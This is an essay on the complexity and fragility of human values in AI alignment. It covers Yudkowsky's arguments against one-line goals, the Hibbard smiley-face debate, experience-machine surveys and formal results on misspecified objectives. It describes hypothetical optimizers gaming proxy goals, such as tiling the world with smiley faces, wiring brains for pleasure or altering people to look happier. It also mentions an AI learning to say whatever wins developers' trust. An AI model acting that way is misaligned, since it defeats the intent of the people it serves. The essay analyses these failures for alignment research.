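# Why short goals such as "make people happy" hide the complexity of human values

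## The claim, and the view of human values behind it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. People who are new to it often suggest giving a powerful AI one goal, such as making people happy or doing good, and letting it work out the details. A goal like this, stated in a few ordinary words and offered as sufficient, is a *one-line goal*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, met so many of these that he classed them, in his December 2007 blog post *Fake Utility Functions*, as a standard type of fast wrong solution to a hard problem.

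Yudkowsky argues that one-line goals look simple only because listeners fill in the many human values that the words leave out. One proposal in the post is to make "complexity" an AI's only goal. When its supporters are asked about a mother's love for her children, Yudkowsky writes, they answer that the AI will see how complicated the relationship is and therefore encourage it. But an AI searching for complexity would go on to look for something more complex. The supporters stop at parental love because they already care about it, and the goal of complexity gives an AI no reason to stop there.

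Yudkowsky made the argument in several posts in late 2007, returned to it in 2008, and set it out most systematically in 2016 on Arbital, an online reference project now hosted on the discussion forum LessWrong. The argument relies on some technical terms. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and an agent following it tries to get the highest number it can. An *optimizer* is any system that searches for the actions or outcomes that score highest on a given measure; a simple example is a route planner looking for the shortest drive. A utility function can have any number of terms, and the dispute is over how many it needs before an optimizer following it would bring about a world that people would want.

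### How much a goal has to contain

Complexity of value is the thesis that what humans value cannot be written as a short rule without losing much of it. Yudkowsky sets it out in *Complexity of value*, the main Arbital page on the subject, last updated in April 2016. The page concerns an AI that must be complete when built, with no later chance to study humans or take their advice. According to Yudkowsky, for that AI to do even adequately right things, its utility function would have to hold a large amount of information. Information here is measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object in a fixed programming language. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program prints them all, whereas a record of two million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

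Yudkowsky attaches two conditions to the thesis. First, it covers only goals that directly describe good outcomes. An instruction such as "find out what people want and do it" points at humans instead, so it falls outside the thesis. The second condition limits computing power. Suppose a tiny program could pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. Human values would then have low Kolmogorov complexity in the strict sense. Yudkowsky rules this program out because it would need an absurd amount of computation and would create and destroy an enormous number of thinking beings. The thesis is therefore about short specifications that developers could find, trust and run, which makes it more practical than the Kolmogorov wording implies, but also harder to state exactly.

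The complexity of value thesis goes a step beyond the better-known *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an AI of any intelligence can have almost any goal. The usual example is an AI that is very good at turning everything it can reach into paperclips. Orthogonality implies that intelligence alone will not make an AI good, but it doesn't imply that a good AI is hard to build. If "the right thing" took scarcely more code to specify than "as many diamonds as possible", a developer could type it in, and the possibility of paperclip maximizers would be a minor worry. Complexity of value implies that no such short specification exists.

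Yudkowsky first cites a list by the American moral philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, a just distribution of goods, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. A natural objection is that most of these are means to one or two of the others, so that people want freedom, for instance, because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky responds by looking for other ways to get the same result. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness and has little power might well give people more freedom, since it has few other ways to make them happier. With great power it would have more effective methods, and the outcome that scores highest is a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom. If that outcome seems to lack something,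 people value freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

*Fake Utility Functions* adds an evolutionary reason to expect a list of this kind. Natural selection produced a parent's love for a child and a child's love for a parent separately, and neither comes from reasoning about some deeper value. Yudkowsky writes that a human brain implements "a thousand shards of desire". This is fairly safe as a description of human motives, but it doesn't establish that every shard belongs in an account of what is *good*. According to the Arbital page, nobody can settle that without first answering some questions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true.

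Yudkowsky also contrasts values with finding out facts. Natural selection shaped human minds to answer questions such as where the fruit trees are, which snakes are poisonous and who is plotting against whom. The same minds later worked out general relativity, which our ancestors never needed. Yudkowsky explains this by arguing that truth-finding has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence. A mind that acquires enough of this core on one set of problems can apply it to very different ones. According to the thesis, values have no such core, so an AI that behaves well on moral problems A, B and C may still fail on an unfamiliar problem D. Yudkowsky even says that developers should be suspicious of an AI that produces correct moral answers with no apparent source, because it is more likely to have learned to say whatever makes them trust it.

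This analogy assumes much of what is in dispute. Many moral philosophers think ethics does have a core, and utilitarians think they can state it in a sentence.

### Intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility

The Arbital page breaks the thesis into three propositions. One of them, *intrinsic complexity*, is that what people want consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. Yudkowsky illustrates it with what he calls a very bad example, an imagined conversation in which a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more correction, a human living in a perfect simulation. When the programmer explains that relationships ought to be real, the AI asks what makes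 a relationship a good one. The AI has to ask at each stage because the programmer's earlier answers do not settle the new question.

*Incompressibility* means that attempts to reduce the facts about human values to one simple principle fail, and that no simple instruction leads to a high-value outcome in some other way. *Fragility* is the thesis that a goal missing a small part of human values can lead to an outcome with little or no value. If an exact specification took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 percent of it. The missing 50 bytes could be the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy the good life that the rest describes.

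For incompressibility Yudkowsky offers a counting argument. A string of 1,000 bytes is 8,000 binary digits long, so there are 2^8000 such strings. A compressed description is itself a string of binary digits, and each description can stand for only one original. The number of descriptions that are 990 bytes (7,920 digits) long or shorter is

2^0 + 2^1 + … + 2^7920 = 2^7921 − 1.

So the share of 1,000-byte strings that anyone could shorten by even ten bytes is less than 2^7921 / 2^8000, or 1 in 2^79, which is about 1 in 600 billion trillion. The page gives the share as fewer than 1 in 1,024, which is true but far too weak, because that is the bound for saving ten *bits*, and ten bytes are eighty bits. For a description of ten bytes or less, enough for ten letters of ordinary text, the bound drops below 1 in 2^7919. No method can beat these bounds, because there are too few short descriptions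 for all the strings.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to strings picked at random, and human values didn't arise that way. Most things that people describe compress well, including English prose, photographs and the motions of the planets. The first thousand digits of pi look random, but a very short program can produce them. Evolution has regularities, and what it produced may have them too. Yudkowsky admits that there is "no central demonstration" that every simple proposal must fail, and presents the count only as a reason to expect failure in advance. Even that reason depends on treating simple values as an unlikely draw from a huge pool. If someone already has an argument for a particular simple principle, that argument has to be answered on its merits.

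### Whether happiness is the only good

Hedonism, the principle with the longest history, holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Its best-known exponent is the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Yudkowsky mentions Bentham's view in passing as an early failed attempt at compression, which dismisses it too quickly. A hedonist can accept Frankena's list as a record of what people pursue and still deny that it refutes hedonism. Knowledge, friendship and freedom usually feel good to have, and a life with all of them but no enjoyment does not seem very good. A person who attends to a pleasant experience also seems to find its goodness in the experience itself, which is hard to say of a good reputation.

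Yudkowsky concedes a fair amount of this in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, another 2007 post. He writes that legislators who banned oral sex would have done better to care only about what people enjoy. He also finds no value in a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody sees them. Everything he values involves people and their experiences in some way.

The post's disagreement with hedonism begins with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told Stock that he would never take such a pill, even if it was more fun than the real thing. He thinks full value requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He also argues that an effect can matter without being the only reason for an action. Someone who takes ibuprofen to keep writing is glad to lose the headache,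 but the relief is not their only reason for taking the pill. Similarly, happiness can follow from nearly everything people do, and can even be the most important result, without being the only thing that matters, which it would have to be for hedonism to be true. Still, Yudkowsky's refusal of the joy pill reflects one man's preferences, and it surprised Stock.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick had turned the same intuition into a general argument in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you like. You would believe that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your brain. Nozick expected nearly everyone to refuse to plug in for life, and for decades textbooks treated the refusal as fatal to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living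 it. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, told the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish". The argument is that the best explanation for people's refusal is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.

Later experiments have weakened that explanation. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers put Nozick's own scenario to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of this literature, *The Experience Machine*.

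Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the case in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had always lived in a machine, and to choose whether to leave. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that he used three versions, with 24 students each. When the real life outside was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of the 24 chose to leave. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did. De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer the life they already have, real or not, which psychologists call status quo bias. His recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), restates the argument.

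The reversal is also flawed, because the bias now favors the machine. Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of 77 students, 54.5 percent said Boris should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

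In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that Boris's machine life is also far more enjoyable, so a person could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 online respondents chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result badly compromised because the form had no option for saying that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The survey partly addressed this, since respondents also explained their choices and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A subtler problem remains, because choosing reality gives up no happiness when the lives are equally happy, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism has a reason to choose it.

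In later surveys, Weijers found that 42 percent of 140 American respondents thought they should accept a permanent place in an experience machine. The share was 68 percent among another 101 respondents, who were told that their family and friends had all accepted places in machines of their own. Much of what looked like attachment to reality may be attachment to particular people. This weakens Nozick's argument but gives little support to the idea that people care only about pleasure. The surveys also covered only what is best for the person choosing. People care about others and what they leave behind too, so hedonism could be the right theory of well-being and still be a poor summary of human values.

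The surveys record first reactions, though, and a hedonist may hope that people would change their minds on reflection. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular participant on LessWrong, raised this possibility in 2011. Suppose that a person's real values are the ones they would still hold in *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which intuitions and principles fit together after enough thought. The complicated desires that evolution left behind might then be only habits of behavior, which people would drop. Another participant asked whether Dai would really discard boredom, an example borrowed from Yudkowsky. Dai answered that boredom was plainly an emotion, but he saw no clear reason to count it as a value, and he thought that each candidate value needed such a reason.

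Some participants replied that they would never give up sympathy or variety, and that such values tend to last because a person who loves someone does not want to stop. Others argued that a brain with so much accidental detail was unlikely to reduce to a neat rule, and were told that nobody had shown simplicity to be rare among things of this kind. Dai's doubt, though limited, still stands. People who begin with a strong pull toward simple principles might reflect their way to simple values while others do not, and we cannot tell from evolutionary history which of them is mistaken. The view also still has defenders on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's own site. A post there from 27 February 2025 is titled "For the Sake of Pleasure Alone", an obvious reply to his title. Its score of minus one reflects how readers received it and does not measure the strength of its argument.

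Even if hedonists are right, someone who wants to give an AI the goal of maximizing happiness must still state what counts as happiness. Philosophers have never agreed on that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a convinced hedonist faces the further question of what pleasure is. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) considers two definitions. The first, from neuroscience, is that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A powerful optimizer could then apply the maximum gloss to people lying motionless on the ground. The second is that pleasure is whatever functions as a reward signal, in a brain or in a computer. The best outcome would then be trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal set to the highest number it can hold.

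The participants in Dai's discussion found more gaps of this sort. They asked whether a program that stores a bigger number in memory feels more pleasure, whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and whether the AI should raise total or average happiness. A hedonist who is content with the trillions of tiny minds may need only a fairly short definition. One who objects that this is not the happiness they had in mind has to say what is missing and, like Yudkowsky's programmer, must then answer one question after another.

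## How a short word hides its content from the person using it

People who propose "make people happy" as a goal for an AI do not feel that they have left anything out. Yudkowsky has offered several explanations for this. They concern ordinary habits of mind, so they should apply even to careful people.

### Goodness feels like one thing

Someone who imagines a universe full of tiny minds at maximum pleasure sees at once that this is a bad version of happiness. Yudkowsky suggested on Arbital that their brain weighs many considerations to reach this judgment, but they are aware only of the result, which feels like a single amount of goodness. This makes it seem easy to tell an AI to produce high-value happiness and avoid the low-value kind, or to teach it the difference from a few examples, as one might teach it to separate red objects from blue ones. He thinks the comparison with color is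 misleading because the border between good and bad happiness depends on many other values, so an AI would need far more examples to learn it.

We cannot confirm this claim by introspection, because it is about what happens outside awareness. But the general pattern is familiar from recognizing faces. People recognize a friend's face instantly, though nobody can write down the rule they use. The ease of a judgment is therefore little evidence of how much processing it took.

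In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore held that "good" names a simple property that nobody can define, much like yellow, but he distinguished this property from the things that have it. Lemons, canaries and egg yolks are all yellow but otherwise have little in common. Moore also rejected the view that pleasure is the only good, and he thought that the value of a whole could differ from the sum of the values of its parts, which makes good things harder to summarize. An engineer can give a machine a camera that detects yellow, but Moore did not think that any instrument could detect goodness. Even if goodness is as simple as he claimed, the engineer would therefore have to describe the good things themselves.

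### Plans that never come to mind

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another of his late-2007 posts, Yudkowsky asks you to imagine that a fire has trapped your elderly mother in a building. You use a wheelchair and can't go in after her, but you have a device called an Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time with a probability that depends on what happens, which makes the outcomes you want more likely. If you toss a fair coin and set the pump to reset 99 percent of the time on heads and 1 percent on tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

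The pump doesn't accept English, so you hold up a photo of your mother, let the scanner find her body, and set the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. There is a button for users who regret their wish, but the pump makes futures in which anyone presses it extremely unlikely, and a burning beam falls on you as you reach for the button.

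A human rescuer might help or pretend not to hear, but would never think of blowing up the building. According to Yudkowsky, the wish sounds safe because people's values exclude terrible plans before they start comparing options, so they see no need to mention those plans.

You could patch the wish by forbidding the pump to scatter the building over a wide area. Your mother then falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. For each patch, you have to foresee a result you don't want and forbid the event that leads to it, and the list would eventually have to record your judgment of every possible course of events. Asking for her survival would be better, but you would also want her unburned and not terrified. You would accept the family dog's death if it saved her, though you would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky asks whether you would accept the death of a convicted murderer, and whether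 it matters if he dies trying to save her. He writes that a description of all these judgments would be finite but not necessarily small, and concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

That is too strong as a general rule. The wish about the coin is harmless, and Yudkowsky makes an exception for genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* proposed that a wish has to include only the values the speaker ranks above it, so you would not need to tell the pump which music you like. That list is still long, because even a mother's rescue ranks below many other things, including the lives of everyone else on the street.

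The pump has no mind, and Yudkowsky added in 2024 that the essay concerns how much a wish must contain, not what an AI could understand. He gives a real case of people overlooking a repellent solution. Some early biologists, among them V. C. Wynne-Edwards, held that selection for small groups would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, especially of immature females. This makes sense in hindsight, since cannibals leave more offspring than animals that hold back. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists missed it because they considered only solutions they would have used themselves. His explanation is plausible, but it concerns one episode and he reached it after the result was known.

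### What counts as a smile

Yudkowsky's main example of a misleadingly simple word comes from Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), which argued that engineers should give machines unconditional love for all humans as their primary emotion. Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, distrusted written laws for robots and worried about a super-intelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. He wanted simple machines to learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

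Hibbard saw some of the dangers. In the same column he warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward the machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to the one who needs it.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as one, and whether a superintelligence with that network as its values would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) argued in *Reply to AIRisk* that these assumptions are contradictory because they require an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

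Yudkowsky answered in an email of 12 June 2006 that a superintelligence could certainly tell the two apart. A program can easily distinguish two pictures that differ in a single pixel by checking whether they are identical. But the pictures alone don't determine whether both *count* as smiles.

Yudkowsky used an old story, which he has never managed to trace to a source, about a neural network the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network sorted the researchers' photos perfectly but failed in the Army's own tests. The tank photos had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize cloudy weather. Hibbard regarded this as a failure of intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that if the researchers had wanted a detector for cloudy days, and the same photos and labels had produced a network that found tanks, they would have called that network stupid too. Which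 network looks stupid depends on what the researchers wanted, and the photos do not contain that information.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), adds a count. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every one of them into yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts. Each labeled example rules out only half of the concepts that remain. After a thousand different examples, the number still consistent with all of them is

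2^(2^65536 − 1000).

The examples alone do not determine which of these the learner picks. The choice also depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. As with the count of compressible strings, this does not show that a real learner will choose badly, since useful learning systems have strong biases that rule out nearly all of the strange concepts.

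In people, that bias includes their purposes. Hibbard rejects the molecular smiley face because he knows it isn't what he wants the AI to make. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. The task has changed what counts as a smile, and the person sorting may not notice. Some new cases also raise moral questions that the old ones never did. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was fought over in court for years. An AI could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody then was on life support.

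Hibbard's best reply, on 15 June 2006, was that people constantly depend on agreeing about how to classify things, and agree well enough to know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it was rewarded for classifications that agreed with theirs. Some cases are ambiguous, he acknowledged, but there is a clear consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

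By then Hibbard had also changed the proposal. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) no longer fixed the machine's idea of happiness in advance. One set of learning processes would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, rewarded when those humans agreed with its judgments. Another set would learn how to act, rewarded according to the first set's judgments of happiness. Hibbard gave heavy weight to long-term happiness so that the machine would not trade it for immediate pleasure, and he counted the dead as maximally unhappy so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. He asked Yudkowsky to criticize this version. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions, thought the 2001 paragraph would be clearer to outside readers, and offered a footnote.

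Hibbard's complaint was fair, because his revised design let people correct the machine when an unfamiliar case came up, which the hard-wired version did not allow. Yudkowsky answered that the same problem now applies to the word "agreement", since a machine might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. The appeal to consensus also depends on machines generalizing from examples much as people do. People start with similar brains, and Hibbard himself wrote in his 2004 paper that evolution gave those brains prior biases that make learning efficient. An AI would need those biases or some substitute. Enough human correction might supply one, but in 2006 neither man had a system to test this on.

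The two sides later agreed in part. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, that any summary of human values a person could write down would certainly be inaccurate. He remained more optimistic about learning them, because he thought a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser replied that capability does not imply motivation.

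In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) later conceded that his 2001 proposal might lead an AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. This failure differs from the smiley faces because an AI could classify every human face correctly and still do it. To prevent it, he proposed that the AI judge possible futures by the values people hold now, before it can change them. The AI would learn those values statistically, much as translation programs did better when they learned from large samples of real language than when they followed rules written by linguists.

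### Defending a goal by its benefits

Yudkowsky's second objection in *Fake Utility Functions* is that supporters of "complexity" argue backward. People who valued only complexity would defend parental love by showing that it makes the world more complex, and they would stop valuing a mother's relationship with her daughter if it became simpler. The supporters instead defend complexity by saying that it protects parental love, so they value love itself. Each benefit they think of makes the goal more attractive to them, although the benefit appeals to values that the goal does not contain.

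This diagnosis is sometimes too quick. A utilitarian may point out that her principle condemns slavery to check it against a judgment she is sure of, which is a normal way to test a theory. One commenter on the post recommended compressing one's morality into as few values as possible, and said that when the compressed version conflicted with the original morality, the original often needed to change. A better test is to ask whether someone would accept an outcome in which complexity rises and parental love disappears. If they would, they do value complexity above love, and if they object, they have found a value missing from their goal.

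### What the length of a word measures

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity makes the general point exact. It is written K(x | y), and it is the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is already available. If x is a novel, K(x) may be millions of bits, but if y is a library that contains the novel, K(x | y) is little more than the length of a shelf number.

Let G be a full specification of what a speaker means by "happy", and let L be everything the listener already knows and values. A listener who has the concept needs to be told only which concept the speaker means. Someone who knows 50,000 words can pick out any one of them with 16 binary digits, because 2^16 is 65,536. For this listener K(G | L) is therefore tiny. A machine that lacks L needs the whole of K(G), and the only general limit on that is

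K(G) ≤ K(G | L) + K(L) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on G or L. The limit is a loose one because K(L), which covers everything in the listener's head, may be enormous.

So the length of a word is evidence about K(G | L) but gives almost no information about K(G). A short word does not show that K(G) is large, since "circle" is about as long as "happy" and a circle has a one-line definition. Whether happiness has one too depends on the arguments about hedonism and human values. Yudkowsky made the practical point in his 2006 email, where he wrote that developers who want the right classification must put additional information into the AI's prior state.

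### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists have measured several related kinds of overconfidence. One is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, described by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002, in which people think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiment, in which participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Ratings fell after the explanations, and people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

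*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the illusion may arise because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Similarly, someone who uses "happy" correctly every day may assume that they could specify what it means. However, the fall in people's ratings of their own understanding may partly reflect a general loss of confidence, since Meyers and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion.

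In her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked some participants to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table and others to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to name about half of them, but listeners named 3 of 120, or 2.5 percent. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine the taps without it. Someone who proposes the goal "make people happy" may similarly find it hard to notice how much the words leave out. Newton's listeners already knew the songs, though, while a listener given this goal may not know the values behind it.

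People also overestimate how far others share their concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans to judge similarity, half of them among animals and half among politicians. Each participant got one target, such as a finch, and chose which of two others was more similar to it. They did this for 36 pairs, each shown twice. Participants repeated their own answer 88 percent of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings in the population. When asked how many people in 100 would agree with them, participants guessed too high.

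This complicates Hibbard's appeal to consensus but doesn't refute it. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still point to the same birds when asked to pick out finches. Hibbard relied on consensus about which things are human, and people agree on that much more than they agree on similarity.

These experiments used zippers, songs, finches and presidents, and none involved writing a goal for an AI, so applying them to one-line goals is an inference, though a plausible one. Researchers could easily design a direct test in which people rate how completely "make people happy" describes what they want, rule on a series of unfamiliar cases using only the words of the goal, and then rate it again.

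## What happens when the bare goal is pursued

In Yudkowsky's dialogue about "worthwhile happiness", each world the programmer rejects maximizes happiness as it has been described to the AI so far. By the time the AI proposes the wired brain, the programmer has already given it explanations and several sets of labeled examples. Yudkowsky concludes that defining worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule that recognizes pictures of cats, which he considers impossible. Programs now recognize cats very well, but they learned to do it from examples rather than from a rule someone wrote.

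### A check for one-line goals

Yudkowsky didn't present the dialogue as a procedure, but together with his other examples it suggests a check that anyone proposing a one-line goal can run:

1. Replace the important word with a *measurable stand-in*, something a machine can detect, such as a smile, a reward signal or an approving click.
2. Find the cheapest world that contains as much of the stand-in as possible, including worlds that no person would think of making.
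3. If you object to that world, name the value behind your objection.
4. Patch the goal, and ask whether the patch supplies that value or only adds another short word for it.

If happiness is measured by a high reward signal, the world that meets the goal with the fewest resources is full of tiny programs. You might object that nobody in it has a life. You change the goal to "human happiness" and get a brain wired to feel happy. You object that this person has nothing to be happy about, so you ask for happiness about real and worthwhile things. Now "real" and "worthwhile" need measures of their own, which raises the same problem. Your goal passes this test if you reach a definition that a machine could apply and you would accept the world that meets it with the fewest resources.

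The check can be unfair. Any goal looks foolish with a bad enough stand-in, which was part of Hibbard's complaint about the smiley faces, so the person who proposes the goal should choose the stand-in. A hedonist may also pass the check by accepting the tiny minds. The second step assumes an optimizer powerful enough to build the world that meets the goal with the fewest resources, and how much harm a missing value does depends heavily on that power.

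### How much a missing value costs

The LessWrong wiki page on Yudkowsky's thesis illustrates fragility with a phone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90 percent similar to your friend. Many other things are less fragile. For example, a stew that lacks one of its ten ingredients is usually still a stew.

Suppose a society has 100 units of resources and spends 25 on each of four goods: happiness, freedom, knowledge and friendship. An optimizer for happiness alone then moves resources from the other three goods until all 100 units go to happiness. The table shows the society's overall value at several points during this shift, under three rules for combining the goods.

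| Happiness, freedom, knowledge, friendship | Fourth root of the product | Sum of square roots | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 20 | 100 |
| 28, 24, 24, 24 | 24.9 | 20.0 | 100 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 100 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 3.1 | 12.8 | 100 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Under the first rule, every good is essential, and the society loses all its value. Under the second, each good has diminishing returns but can partly replace the others, and half the value survives. Under the plain sum, a unit of happiness fully makes up for a unit of friendship, so no value is lost. A weak optimizer that reaches only 28 units of happiness does almost no harm under any of the rules. Fragility therefore depends on how values combine and how strong the optimizer is. Consciousness probably belongs in the first column, since a world with nobody in it seems worthless whatever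 else it contains. A good reputation seems to fit the second column better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a fixed goal that includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for resources. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and score higher.

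An attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it is, in the sense that the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any level you care to name:

- For every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are physically possible and worth at least *u* must be closed and bounded. Roughly, going too far in any direction has to make the world either impossible or bad.
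- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

For example, the first condition holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, each further unit of an attribute adds at least some fixed amount to the cost, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks toward zero.

In the 100-unit example, nothing can fall below zero, so maximizing happiness alone is guaranteed only to reduce freedom, knowledge and friendship to zero. Ruin would be guaranteed only if at least one of them could fall much further, as freedom might under worsening oppression. The plain sum does not meet the first condition, because the society could keep trading friendship for happiness forever with no overall loss.

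Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement quality scores about 7.1 on each and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1, about 30 percent below the best. Their theorem covers only a fixed goal. A person who keeps revising the goal can keep improving the outcome, provided that the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and does not obstruct the revisions.

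How much would a safe fixed goal have to contain? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower limit for a very capable agent whose goal scores only outcomes:

information needed ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the best chance such an agent has of bringing about any one exact outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. *D* measures the gap between an acceptable result and the result of optimizing a randomly chosen goal. It grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by *p* accounts for the fact that most outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the goal has to rank a great many alternatives. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes of information, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

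The limit is very sensitive to these inputs. If an acceptable result is worth 0.5 and a random goal yields about 0.001, *D* is only about 4 bits. With *p* at one in a billion, the limit is about half a gigabyte. Any one-line goal is far shorter than that, but developers routinely train AI systems on much more data.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is untrue of human values. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that the limit stays high if the outcomes in a group are all reachable or all unreachable together. That seems doubtful for broad groups, since a future in which nobody on your street dies this year is far easier to reach than any exact future. They also prove that, under a mild condition, a goal with very little information can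 still make things better if the agent optimizes it weakly enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The second row of the table makes this plausible, since the weak optimizer there gives up very little of the other goods.

### Doubts about fragility

In 2019, the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned whether small errors in a goal usually do so much damage. *An even deeper atheism* (2024), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, recounts her point that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather specific, since they delete one whole value, such as boredom or consciousness, and keep the rest. Grace compared this to drawing a face without a nose. The result doesn't look like a normal face, but machine-learning systems don't make that kind of mistake when they learn to draw faces. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, replied that the test should be whether the image a system rates as *most* face-like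 looks human. An ordinary generated face doesn't settle that, because the system drew a typical face and didn't search for an extreme one.

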